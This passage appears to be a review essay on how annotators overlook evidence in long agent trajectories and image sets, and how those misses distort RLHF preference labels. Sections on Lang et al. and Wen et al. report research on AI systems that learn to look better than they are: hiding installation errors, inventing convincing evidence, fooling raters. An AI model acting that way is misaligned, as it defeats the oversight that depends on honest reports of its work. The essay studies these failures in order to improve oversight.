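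The expert rejected 8 of 30 accepted trajectories, or 27 per cent. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but that term means the share of real failures that annotators accept, and finding it requires knowing how many failures there were. If the 27 per cent held for all 312 labelled successes among the trajectories that the agent ended by itself, about 83 of them would be failures. Adding the 283 labelled failures gives 366 failures in total, so the false-positive rate would be 83 out of 366, or 23 per cent. Also counting the 663 failures among trajectories that ran out of steps would lower it to 8 per cent, because most of those were easy to reject.

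The estimate is also rough because it comes from a sample of 30, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 14 to 44 per cent. The expert applied another team's outcome rules and checked only trajectories labelled as successes, so the recheck could find wrongly accepted trajectories but not wrongly rejected ones. Still, it suggests that labels with 89.3 per cent agreement can include a substantial number of doubtful successes.

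Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for errors in the other direction by examining 150 trajectories that the benchmarks' checking programs had scored as failures, 93 of them from the set by Lù and Kazemnejad. Two AI models judged all 150, and two groups of people judged 104, including every trajectory on which the models had disagreed. They concluded that 16 of the 150 were successes and that another seven had failed because the task was broken.

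The two human groups gave the same verdict on 85.6 per cent of these difficult cases, with a κ of 0.59. Dong and colleagues also had the models judge the trajectories again without the screenshots. One model changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and detected 8 trajectories wrongly marked as failures, down from 14. The other changed 13 verdicts and detected 6, down from 10. The action log alone was often not enough to recognise a success, and an annotator who relies on it and skips most of the images may also miss successes.

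### Failures that are known in advance

Rechecking replaces one person's opinion with another's. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (October 2026) published a dataset that avoids this problem for failures by constructing them. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar requests that differed in one important requirement, then carried out both themselves while software recorded the screen. Each recording should be a success when paired with its own request and a failure when paired with the other, however competent it looks.

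In one of these failures, the user asks for a logo with a triangular accent. Somewhere in the 115 steps, the person in the recording draws a pentagon instead, then recolours and exports it as requested. The finished logo looks fine to anyone who does not compare the shape with the request.

The trajectories have a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358, and most involve two applications. The 425 pairs gave 850 candidate successes and 850 candidate failures.

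Confirming the successes was difficult. After the first review, 462 candidate successes still needed a decision. The team kept 135 and removed 327 because it could not resolve the reviewers' concerns. The 327 removed were 38 per cent of all the candidates, even though every candidate was a recording of a professional trying to do exactly what was requested. Some of the professionals presumably made mistakes, and in other cases the screenshots may not have shown enough to prove success. Removing these recordings, like removing disputed preference pairs, leaves out the cases that annotators would be most likely to misjudge.

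Reviewers had less trouble with the 850 failures. They spent 212.5 hours on them, or 15 minutes each, and rejected none. For a trajectory of 121 steps, 15 minutes allows about seven seconds per screenshot. But the reviewers were also sorting the failures by type, so they probably knew that the requests had been swapped and could look for the difference between them. Two other rounds of review took 1.7 and 1.2 hours per recording. Fifteen minutes is therefore a poor estimate of how long someone needs to judge a trajectory without knowing what may be wrong with it.

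The perfect score does not measure human accuracy either, because Lù and colleagues did not collect independent judgements from annotators unaware of the swap. They also say they have no figure for agreement between annotators.

The best automatic verifier tested, GPT-5.5 working through a coding tool that let it open files, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9 per cent on the 528 hardest trajectories. This is the average of its accuracy on successes (71.8 per cent) and on failures (90.0 per cent), so guessing would give 50 per cent. The 528 were chosen because three other models had often misjudged them. On the remaining 683, the same system scored 92.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

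These systems viewed only a small share of the screenshots. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 images per trajectory on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 about eight, though both could also read the full list of actions. When GPT-5.5 received every screenshot at a reduced size, its accuracy on the hard subset fell to 68.6 per cent. The smaller model Qwen 3.6 27B improved from 70.4 per cent when it chose which screenshots to open to 77.6 per cent when it received all of them, merged into pictures of four. The two conditions differ in image size and software as well as coverage, so the results don't show whether it is better to see everything or to choose well.

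The final screenshot was useless on its own, as a model that received only the request and that screenshot scored 49 per cent. With the request and the list of actions but no screenshots, the score was 58 per cent. Without the request, Qwen 3.6 27B called nearly 99 per cent of the trajectories successful, regardless of their actual outcome. A person who judges by whether the work looks competent overall would presumably do much the same.

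The verifiers had most trouble with side effects, where the agent does what the user wanted but also something the user did not ask for. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepted a trajectory in which the agent posted a status update to a channel that the whole company reads. GPT-5.5 detected and correctly classified 78 per cent of the failures in which the agent did not achieve the main goal, but only 24 per cent of those with a harmful side effect. This score also counts a rejected trajectory as wrong if the verifier gives the wrong type of failure, so it understates how many side effects were detected. Even so, the pattern resembles the laboratory results for broad targets, since a request cannot list every side effect the judge should look for.

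### What the agreement figures can and cannot be compared on

Several other teams have measured how often annotators agree about trajectories. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two to four graduate students labelled each of 931 trajectories of agents using phone apps. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked each rubric item pass or fail in long workflows across several applications, and a second annotator repeated 30 per cent of the work for three agents.

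In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged one action at a time on whether it served the user's request. Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* (2026) knew that the agent had failed, and their task was to find the step that caused the failure.

| What annotators judged | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Web tasks, outcome, before seeing the verifier | 79.6% | 0.57 |
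| Web tasks, one agent on one benchmark | 89.3% | not given |
| Web and desktop tasks, mostly disputed cases | 85.6% | 0.59 |
| Phone tasks | 88.4% | about 0.77, calculated from the share of successes |
| Cross-application workflows, three agents | 89.2 to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| One given action at a time | not given | 0.84 (Fleiss' κ, for three annotators) |
| Finding the step that caused a failure | 40.3% | not given |

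Agreement between annotators depends partly on how often the agent succeeds, so higher agreement doesn't show that phone tasks are easier to judge than web tasks, or that long workflows are easiest of all. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, agreement was highest for an agent that hardly ever succeeded. The published figures imply that annotators called about 5 per cent of its trajectories successes and agreed on 98.6 per cent of them. For the agent that succeeded most often, roughly 37 per cent of the time, they agreed on 89.2 per cent. An agent that gets stuck on the second screen is easy to mark as a failure. Agents that usually come close to finishing give annotators much more to disagree about, and agents have been getting better.

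Annotation methods also differ. A rubric directs the annotator to particular requirements. *OSReward* (2026) instead had three annotators write down their reasons for every verdict, partly to discourage snap judgements. Disagreements went to more experienced reviewers, and the work took about 800 hours in total. Writing reasons may lead people to look more carefully, but no comparison with annotators who gave only a verdict shows how much it helps.

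The sharpest contrast is between the last two rows of the table. Annotators agree well on whether an action was justified when somebody points it out, but when they have to find the decisive action themselves, they name the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time, and 38.1 per cent of the pairs of answers are more than 20 steps apart. We would expect this if search is the hard part, as it was in the laboratory when people looked for vague targets among many objects.

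Other differences could produce the same gap. Two people may agree on what happened but disagree on which of several mistakes was the cause. The single actions were also unusually clear. One annotator had already removed uninformative steps, 44 per cent of the remaining actions were off-task, and more than half of those followed malicious instructions planted on the screen. The guidelines told annotators to accept any action that could plausibly help the user. By contrast, *SeekJudge* (2026) labels only about one in ten steps as errors. People judging such steps one at a time might well miss a larger share of the errors, because rare targets are easy to overlook.

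### Agreement by length of trajectory

No study appears to have published annotators' accuracy on short and long trajectories of the same kind, which would be the most useful figure for this question. Nor does any study appear to break down agreement by length. Rosset and colleagues argue that verifiers that see only part of the evidence do worse on long trajectories, but their tables give results for whole datasets.

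The phone trajectories are mostly too short to help, since only 12 of the 931 have more than 48 screenshots. They do show that the value of extra images depends on the task. Models that saw only the final screenshot were right 80.5 to 85.5 per cent of the time, and giving them up to 48 screenshots raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of screenshots while holding the total number of pixels constant. Accuracy was about the same with a limit of 12 larger images as with 48 smaller ones, and fell by three to four points when the limit was 192 very small ones. That last result concerns image quality as much as quantity, and the judges were models rather than people.

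Two of the other datasets could answer this directly. *SeekJudge* balances its tasks across trajectory lengths, so it could be used to compare how well people do at each length. The swapped recordings of Lù and colleagues would be better, because the correct label of each failure is known and 83 of the 1,373 trajectories have at least 200 steps. Annotators who did not know about the swap could judge them under a fixed time limit per screenshot. If they accepted a larger share of the failures in longer trajectories, the extra screenshots would be the likely reason, provided that the requests behind the longer trajectories did not also contain more requirements to check.

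## What missed images do to the label and to the trained model

Without measurements, a simple model can show how label accuracy might depend on the number of images. All of its numbers are assumed. An annotator has 120 seconds to look at the photographs of the house before choosing between answer A, which correctly reports the stain, and answer B, which is more fluent but denies it. As before, only one photograph shows the stain.

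### Two minutes to look

The annotator spends 6 seconds on each photograph, so they can open 20, which they pick at random. If they open the one with the stain, they recognise it 80 per cent of the time and choose A. If they don't find the stain, they choose A only 40 per cent of the time, because B is more fluent. With N photographs, the chance f of finding the stain is 0.8 when N is 20 or less. For larger sets it is

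f = 0.8 × 20/N

and the accuracy of the label is

f + 0.4 × (1 − f)

With 40 photographs, the annotator opens half of them, so f is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. In the other 60 per cent of cases they choose A 40 per cent of the time, which adds 0.24 and brings the total probability of choosing A to 0.64.

| Photographs | Share opened | Chance of finding the stain | Label accuracy | Majority of three independent annotators |
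|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 50% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 25% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 120 | 17% | 13% | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Accuracy drops below one half once there are more than 96 photographs, but only because B has the better style. If annotators who found nothing tossed a coin instead, accuracy would be 0.70 for 40 photographs and 0.57 for 120, and would never fall below 0.50. If those annotators chose A only 20 per cent of the time, accuracy would be 0.52 for 40 photographs and 0.31 for 120.

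Doubling the time to 240 seconds raises accuracy to 0.88 for 40 photographs but only to 0.56 for 120. Working twice as fast also lets the annotator open all 40, which improves accuracy as long as they still recognise the stain more than 40 per cent of the time. If answer A names the photograph, the annotator can go straight to it, and accuracy is 0.88 for a set of any size.

The model leaves out the set-size effect, which would lower the 80 per cent as the set grows. It also treats every opened photograph as fully searched, although eye-tracking shows that radiologists leave parts of their images unexamined. The fixed 40 per cent is too simple, because someone who has opened all ten photographs and found nothing has more reason to doubt A than someone who has opened 20 of 120. Real accuracy might therefore fall less steeply. The model also covers only pairs in which A is right. If A had invented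 the stain, a preference for B would produce the correct label.

### Asking three annotators

If each of three annotators is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For 40 photographs this is 0.262 + 0.442 = 0.70, a small improvement on a single annotator's 0.64. For 120 photographs it is 0.47, slightly worse than a single annotator's 0.48, because voting makes the more likely outcome, right or wrong, even more likely.

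Independence requires the annotators to open different photographs. Suppose all three instead start at photo 1 of 40 and stop at photo 20. When the stain is in the first half, each is right 88 per cent of the time and the majority 96 per cent. When it is in the second half, each is right 40 per cent of the time and the majority 35 per cent. On average, the majority is right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a single annotator. With very many annotators, the majority would be right only half the time, which is worse than asking one person. Double reading in radiology also works better when the two readers miss different things.

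### Random errors and the number of labels

Wrong labels harm training less when they are random. Suppose every label has the same probability e of being wrong, regardless of the answers' content. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. The signal shrinks by that factor, while the scatter of individual labels stays about the same. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to learn equally well.

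At an accuracy of 0.88, e is 0.12 and the developer needs about 1.7 times as many labels. At 0.64 the factor is 12.8, and at 0.52 it is 625.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same dependence for a modified form of DPO, the training method that needs no separate reward model. If L is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite label, their loss is

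[(1 − e) L − e L′] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on correct labels. They proved that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. The proof assumes a simplified type of model and a known flip rate, and it gives an upper limit on the shortfall, so 12.8 is a rough guide to the effect of noise.

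Labeling each pair several times doesn't reduce the total number of labels needed to make up for errors. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares training on single labels with first cleaning the labels by majority vote. Both methods need a total number of labels proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the label error rate, and voting does slightly worse.

Enough labels can overcome random errors because these errors do not change which model fits the data best. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains this property for two-way classification in general. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a reward model that is wrong on a share R of pairs will disagree with a share e + (1 − 2e)R of the labels. With e at 0.36, a reward model that is wrong on 10 per cent of pairs disagrees with 38.8 per cent of the labels,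 and one that is wrong on 30 per cent disagrees with 44.4 per cent. The noise narrows the gap between the two models from 20 points to 5.6, but the better model still disagrees with fewer labels.

### Errors that favour the same answer

In the house model, by contrast, every wrong label favours answer B. A reward model that reproduces the annotators' choices exactly will set r_A − r_B to ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of annotators who choose A. A then leads by 1.99 points with 10 photographs, 0.58 with 40 and 0.08 with 80, but trails by 0.08 with 120. Collecting a million more labels of the same kind would only make these estimates more precise.

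*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the same process for biases caused by the annotator's condition during labeling. If such a bias moves the chance of preferring one answer from 0.50 to 0.53, the reward model learns the shift as if it were a real preference, and training the AI model on its scores can make the bias more visible. Annotators who work under the same conditions may share the bias.

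Mixing small and large image sets in a dataset may offer some protection. If half the pairs have 10 photographs and half have 120, annotators choose A 68 per cent of the time overall, so a reward model that applies one rule to both will still prefer A. It could learn the opposite rule for large sets only if it took their size into account. But small biases can also grow. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that a reward model may rely on a surface feature more heavily than the people whose labels it learned from.

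In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels in a public dataset of text conversations to measure how wrong labels affect reward models. Reversing about 16 per cent of labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, it took about 33 per cent. The usual quality check, the share of pairs ranked correctly, fell by only 0.9 points when 10 per cent of labels were reversed.

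Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. A reward model trained with half its labels reversed chose no better than chance, yet the scores of its chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Its scores also correlated more strongly with answer length than those of a model trained on the original labels.

The effect depended heavily on which labels Wu reversed. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its preference on 40 per cent of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44 per cent). Reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps changed only 23 per cent. Wu's pairs contained no images, but missed images might do damage closer to that of reversing small-gap pairs, since they cause errors where the correct answer is hard to establish. However, a pair that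 is hard for an annotator with 40 photographs can still have a large score gap.

Asking annotators to justify their choices may not expose these errors. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared answers and then explained their choice on a page that sometimes showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and some praised details of the rejected answer.

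### What RLHF learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of RLHF with annotators who see only part of what an AI system did. The system passes through a sequence of states s with a true value G(s), called the return. (This G has nothing to do with the agreement coefficient.) The annotator receives only an observation o and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability of each sequence given what they saw. They judge by the expected return under that belief, written (B·G)(o), and prefer o to o′ with probability

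σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

where β measures how consistently they follow their judgement. An algorithm that assumes the annotator saw everything will treat (B·G)(o) as the true return. It therefore learns how good each sequence looks, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs.

The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which a sequence looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse. If J is the average true return of a policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) and J_obs is its average apparent return, then, with both errors also averaged,

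J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose that the policy RLHF selects looks better than the truly best policy but has a lower true return. Then either E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower, because nothing else in the equation can make up the difference. Lang and colleagues name the two possibilities:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy raises its apparent return and makes people overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: the policy makes people underestimate it less, but at a cost to the true return.

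In the examples, an agent installs software and the annotator reads a log. The agent inflates its performance if it hides the error messages from a failed installation. It overjustifies if it prints a long log the user does not want in order to prove that an installation worked. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early RLHF experiment in which annotators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand for being in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it.

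### When the true reward can be recovered

If a developer knows what annotators believed, their labels may still reveal what they value. Lang and colleagues prove that the labels determine the return, up to a constant that does not affect behaviour, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here im Γ is the set of returns that some reward function could produce, and ker B is the set of changes to the return that cancel out under every belief the annotator might hold. If a change belongs to both sets, no number of labels can show whether to include it.

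In the house example, suppose half of all reported stains are real, and the annotator has opened 20 of the 40 photographs without finding the stain. Under the earlier assumptions, the annotator would find no stain 60 per cent of the time if it is real and every time if it is not. The probability that the report is true is therefore 0.6 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.375, so the annotator has reason to doubt answer A even if both answers read equally well.

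Suppose a true report is worth 1 and an invented one −1, compared with an answer that does not mention water. The annotator values A at 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25, although it is worth 1. But someone who valued true reports at −1 and invented ones at 0.2 would also arrive at −0.25. If every annotator were in this position, nobody could tell from the labels whether an annotator wants real stains reported or prefers invented reports to true ones.

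Labels from people who saw more of the images can resolve the ambiguity. Labels from annotators who found the stain show how much they value a true report, and labels from those who searched a whole set and found nothing show how much they value an invented one. Lang and Forré generalise this idea by describing beliefs in terms of features, such as "reports a real defect", instead of complete sequences of events. The ambiguity disappears when the annotators' beliefs, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur.

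A log of opened photographs would show the developer only part of what each annotator believed, because it would leave out what they noticed and how much they thought they had checked. But Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about beliefs cause only small errors in the return when there is no ambiguity. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly derives a limit on how much errors in estimated beliefs affect the reward.

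So far, the evidence that such corrections work comes from very small simulations. Lang and colleagues tried four versions of the installation task with a simulated annotator. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a variant given the annotator's beliefs found it three times, once by luck. Lang and Forré suggest building belief models from large AI models, but they have not tested this.

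The theory fits unopened photographs only loosely. It assumes an annotator who has no access to the missing information, whereas the annotator with 40 photographs could open photo 31 but runs out of time. The result about inflation and overjustification also assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, which is false if people open photographs at random. The theory excludes any direct influence of the system's actions on what people observe, but a summary can direct attention to a photograph by naming it. A model that has overlooked the stain cannot learn to hide it, though it could learn that short, reassuring summaries score well.

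*RLHS* (2025) extends the argument from evidence that people cannot see to uncertainty about the future. It proposes collecting feedback after showing people a simulation of an answer's consequences.

### People with three minutes to check

The best-known experiment on this problem used text and computer programs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Finishing the passage in that time would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute, so participants had to skip or skim, much like an annotator with too many images. Programmers had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

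The participants judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and did not provide the training labels. For the reading task, the reward models learned either from earlier human judgements made without a time limit or from general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, the reward was passing the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in outputs people approved | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
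|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. After training, the models in the reading task invented more convincing evidence, and the programs were harder to read but passed the tests people wrote for them. Participants seemed to try at least as hard, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions of the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

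Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that the reward models for the reading task had never received the story, so they could not tell a true argument from a plausible one. The model in training saw only a short extract from the opening, and in about 87 per cent of cases this lacked the information needed to answer. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real annotators cannot check long texts either.

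Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general chatbot preferences as the reward. They supplied the full story, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in their reproduction of the original set-up it had fallen as the reward rose. Withholding the story therefore prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but did not by itself make accuracy fall.

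They did not repeat the human tests, the programming experiment or the version with task-specific rewards. The rise in accepted errors is still a real result for the models that people judged, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. For image-based answers, the comparison with and without the story is more useful. A reward model without access to photo 31 has the same problem as one without access to the story, even if every annotator found the stain.

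### Giving reliable labels more weight

Developers could try to find the bad labels and reduce their influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method that does this for data with several labels per pair.

The method estimates a table of error rates for each annotator j, in which C_j(t, k) is the probability that they give label k when the true label is t. For each possible true label, it multiplies the probabilities of all the labels that annotators gave, then weights the result by how common that true label is. It alternates between inferring the true labels from the error rates and the error rates from the true labels until the estimates stop changing. It then gives more influence in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

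With DPO on a dataset of 10,461 pairs, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent on one benchmark of difficult requests. With a different training method and base model, the score on another benchmark rose more, from 73.1 to 80.1 per cent. Scores fell slightly in a few comparisons. Part of the benefit probably comes from leaving out doubtful pairs, since the share classed as ties and therefore removed rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

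Multiplying the probabilities is justified only if annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose three annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time, and A and B are equally likely to be correct. If all three choose B, the method gives B a probability of 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5 per cent. If they all chose B because they stopped at photo 20, the method gives that same high probability to the wrong label.

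The method would also give a pair more weight when every annotator missed the stain than when one of them found it. With the settings Huang and colleagues tested, three equally reliable annotators who agree give a pair a weight of 0.88, while a two-to-one split gives 0.54. An annotator who keeps finding stains that the others miss will look unreliable. Annotators' errors would coincide to some extent even if they all opened photographs at random, because everyone misses more in large sets. In the mixed dataset with 10 or 120 photographs per pair, two annotators would both be wrong on 14 per cent of pairs, compared with 10 per cent if their errors were independent.

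Other corrections estimate how often true labels turn into wrong ones across the whole dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that this approach can be brittle for reward models. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) needs only one label per pair. It first trains a model on all the labels, then weights each label by comparing it with that model's prediction. A label with weight 1 counts in full, one with weight ½ has no effect, and one with weight 0 counts as its opposite. The trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent.

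Their theory lets errors depend on the content of the answers, so it suits missed images better than a single flip rate does. But it requires the first model to favour the correct answer. At an accuracy of 0.48, the first model would favour B slightly, and the method might leave the labels unchanged because it ignores mild disagreements. If B's style were appealing enough to cut accuracy to 0.31, the method could start to discount or reverse the labels of the few annotators who had found the stain.

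## Splitting the images into parts or among reviewers

Developers can show the photographs in smaller parts or divide the work of reviewing them among several people. They can also split the answer into claims and have someone check each one. These methods may reveal a stain that every annotator missed, which giving some labels more weight cannot do.

### Whole scenes or a stream of segments

*Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, by Krystina Diaz and colleagues, tests whether people find more when they see a picture in pieces. In the main experiments, students looked for Waldo, a character in children's picture books, in crowded drawings. They saw each drawing either whole for 2.4 seconds or as 16 segments shown one after another in the same spot for 150 milliseconds each, so the total viewing time was equal. Nobody could stop early. Half of the drawings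 contained Waldo.

| Experiment and display | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: whole drawing | 49.6% | 10.5% | 39.1 | 1.05 |
| 2: segments in one spot | 65.2% | 16.5% | 48.6 | 1.40 |
| 4: whole drawing | 68.0% | 6.5% | 61.4 | not given |
| 4: segments in one spot | 78.0% | 13.3% | 64.7 | not given |
| 4: segments that move around the screen | 50.7% | 18.3% | 32.4 | not given |
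| 5: whole drawing | 51.8% | 8.8% | 43.0 | 1.24 |
| 5: segments in one spot | 70.0% | 14.3% | 55.7 | 1.68 |
| 5: segments that move | 48.1% | 24.7% | 23.4 | 0.72 |
| 5: segments that move, with a cue | 69.7% | 20.5% | 49.2 | 1.49 |

In Experiment 2, the segments made people more willing to report Waldo, which raised both hits and false alarms, but d′ also rose. The advantage was less clear in Experiment 4. Calculating d′ from that experiment's average rates gives about 1.98 for whole drawings and 1.88 for segments, so the extra hits may have come entirely from a lower criterion. The whole-drawing condition was the same in all three experiments, yet its hit rate ranged from 50 to 68 per cent, so the groups of students evidently differed considerably.

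People did much worse when each segment appeared at its own place on the screen, because they had to spend part of the 150 milliseconds moving their eyes there. In Experiment 5, a cross marked the next place for 250 milliseconds before the segment appeared, and the hit rate recovered. Diaz and colleagues conclude that people who search a whole drawing lose time to eye movements, and estimate the loss at 15 to 25 per cent of the search. Each movement takes 40 to 50 milliseconds, during which people see very little. The researchers also tested whether segments help by hiding the surrounding clutter, but putting another crowded drawing around the segments made no reliable difference.

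However, they did not record eye movements, and the stream of segments also ensured that every part of the drawing appeared where people were looking. Including pauses, the cued segments took nearly nine seconds per drawing, and no group searched a whole drawing for that long. In a pilot study, 12 people who searched whole images at their own pace took 4.2 seconds on average and found 88 per cent of the targets, more than in any segmented condition. The pilot may have used easier images, but a little more time could help more than segmentation.

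A set of house photographs is already divided into separate images, so annotators would probably benefit most from the automatic advance. Software that shows every photograph for a fixed time ensures that photo 31 appears. It would have to show each one for much longer than 150 milliseconds, because a faint stain is harder to recognise than a character whose picture people have just seen.

The extra false alarms would also matter more if stains were rare. If only 20 of 1,000 drawings contained Waldo and the rates from Experiment 2 still held, using segments would raise hits from 10 to 13 and false alarms from 103 to 162. Diaz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the lower criterion might offset the caution people develop when targets are rare. However, in an earlier experiment reported in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), showing people one half of a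 display and then the other did not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

### Making people open every image

Annotation software could also require an action, such as a click, to see each image. Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) studied a task of this kind in *No stone unturned*. People rotated virtual cubes with the mouse to look for a letter T among Ls on the faces. The first experiment used four cubes (24 faces) and the second used eight (48 faces). A T was present in half of the trials for one group and in a tenth for the other.

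Unlike in ordinary visual search, people here did not quit sooner when targets were rare. In trials without a T, both groups revealed about 95 per cent of the faces, turned the cubes at about the same speed and took about the same time to answer. Doubling the number of cubes made participants slightly more thorough.

They still missed more targets when these were rare, although they received no feedback after the practice trials. Cox found that, without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses, but Cox's rare targets appeared twice as often. In the cube experiments, the T had been on the screen in 96 per cent of the common-target group's misses and 92 per cent of the rare-target group's. Dewis and colleagues think people demanded more evidence when targets were rare, and that handling the cubes may also have left them less attention for looking.

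If the same were true of house photographs, a log of opened images would identify at most 4 to 8 per cent of the misses. A complete log would also be easy to produce. The experiment counted a face as revealed once it had been visible for 250 milliseconds, and at that speed an annotator could click through 40 photographs in ten seconds.

A set of 40 photographs is close in size to the set of 48 faces, but each face held only one letter, and people could search all 48 in about 40 seconds. Dewis and colleagues expect people to be less thorough in messier searches, where it is harder to keep track of what they have checked.

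### Planted targets instead of a second reader

If people overlook rare targets after opening the right image, one remedy is to make targets more common. In a 2007 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks of X-rayed luggage in which half the bags contained a target, and told people after each of these bags whether they were right. This kept misses from rising among the ordinary bags, where targets were rare, but increased false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect of such blocks wears off within a few dozen trials, so they spread planted targets through the whole task.

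They compared this with the system that Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, uses for mammograms. Two people examine every image, and a third decides when they disagree. In the alternative, only one person examined each image, which freed time for catch trials, extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. People knew about the catch trials and received feedback on them. Reviewers then examined the ordinary images in which someone had reported a target.

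The first experiment used a faint letter T on a noisy background. Catch trials probably increased both hits and false alarms, and there was weak evidence that they raised d′. People searched for 22.8 seconds before answering "absent", compared with 13.5 seconds without catch trials. The second experiment used fuzzy discs that resembled tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. Hits increased again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 per cent, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

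Only seven pairs of searchers took part in each experiment, and the two systems used different review rules. In the system with catch trials, a target counted as found if either of two reviewers confirmed it, which would by itself raise both hits and false alarms. The comparison is therefore between complete systems and cannot isolate the effect of the planted targets.

Planted pairs could still be useful for preference labels. A developer who removes a true statement about a stain from one of two identical summaries knows the other is better, and can count how often annotators choose it. Chen and Howe's results suggest that these pairs would also make annotators more likely to mistake shadows for stains.

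### Two readers and an arbiter

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that double reading, with an arbiter for disagreements, is standard in European breast screening, while single reading is normal in the United States. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the second reader found 82 cancers in addition to the 616 found by single reading. This raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 mammograms, but it also raised false-positive recalls, in which healthy women return for further tests, from 24.4 to 28.7 per 1,000.

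Arbitration can remove many of the unnecessary recalls. AHRQ PSNet's *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (2018) summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 English mammograms in which adding a second reader led to more detected cancers and fewer recalls than if the first reader had decided alone.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, give figures from before and after arbitration. In the part of the study with two human readers, they took the original decisions on 45,602 women in London and had new pairs of readers arbitrate.

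| Two human readers | Cancers recalled | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if either reader recalls | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| After arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |

The figures for cancers are low because they include cancers that doctors discovered up to 39 months later, many of which may not have been visible. Arbitration prevented the recall of about 2,300 healthy women, but also of about 56 women with cancer, about 26 of whom had cancers that the original screening had found.

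Arbiters can therefore overrule a correct finding, and they usually have no chance to correct a shared miss. If two annotators both overlook the stain, they agree, so the case never goes to an arbiter. Chen and Howe cite laboratory results in which two people searching for rare targets tended to miss the same ones, so together they did no better than the better searcher alone.

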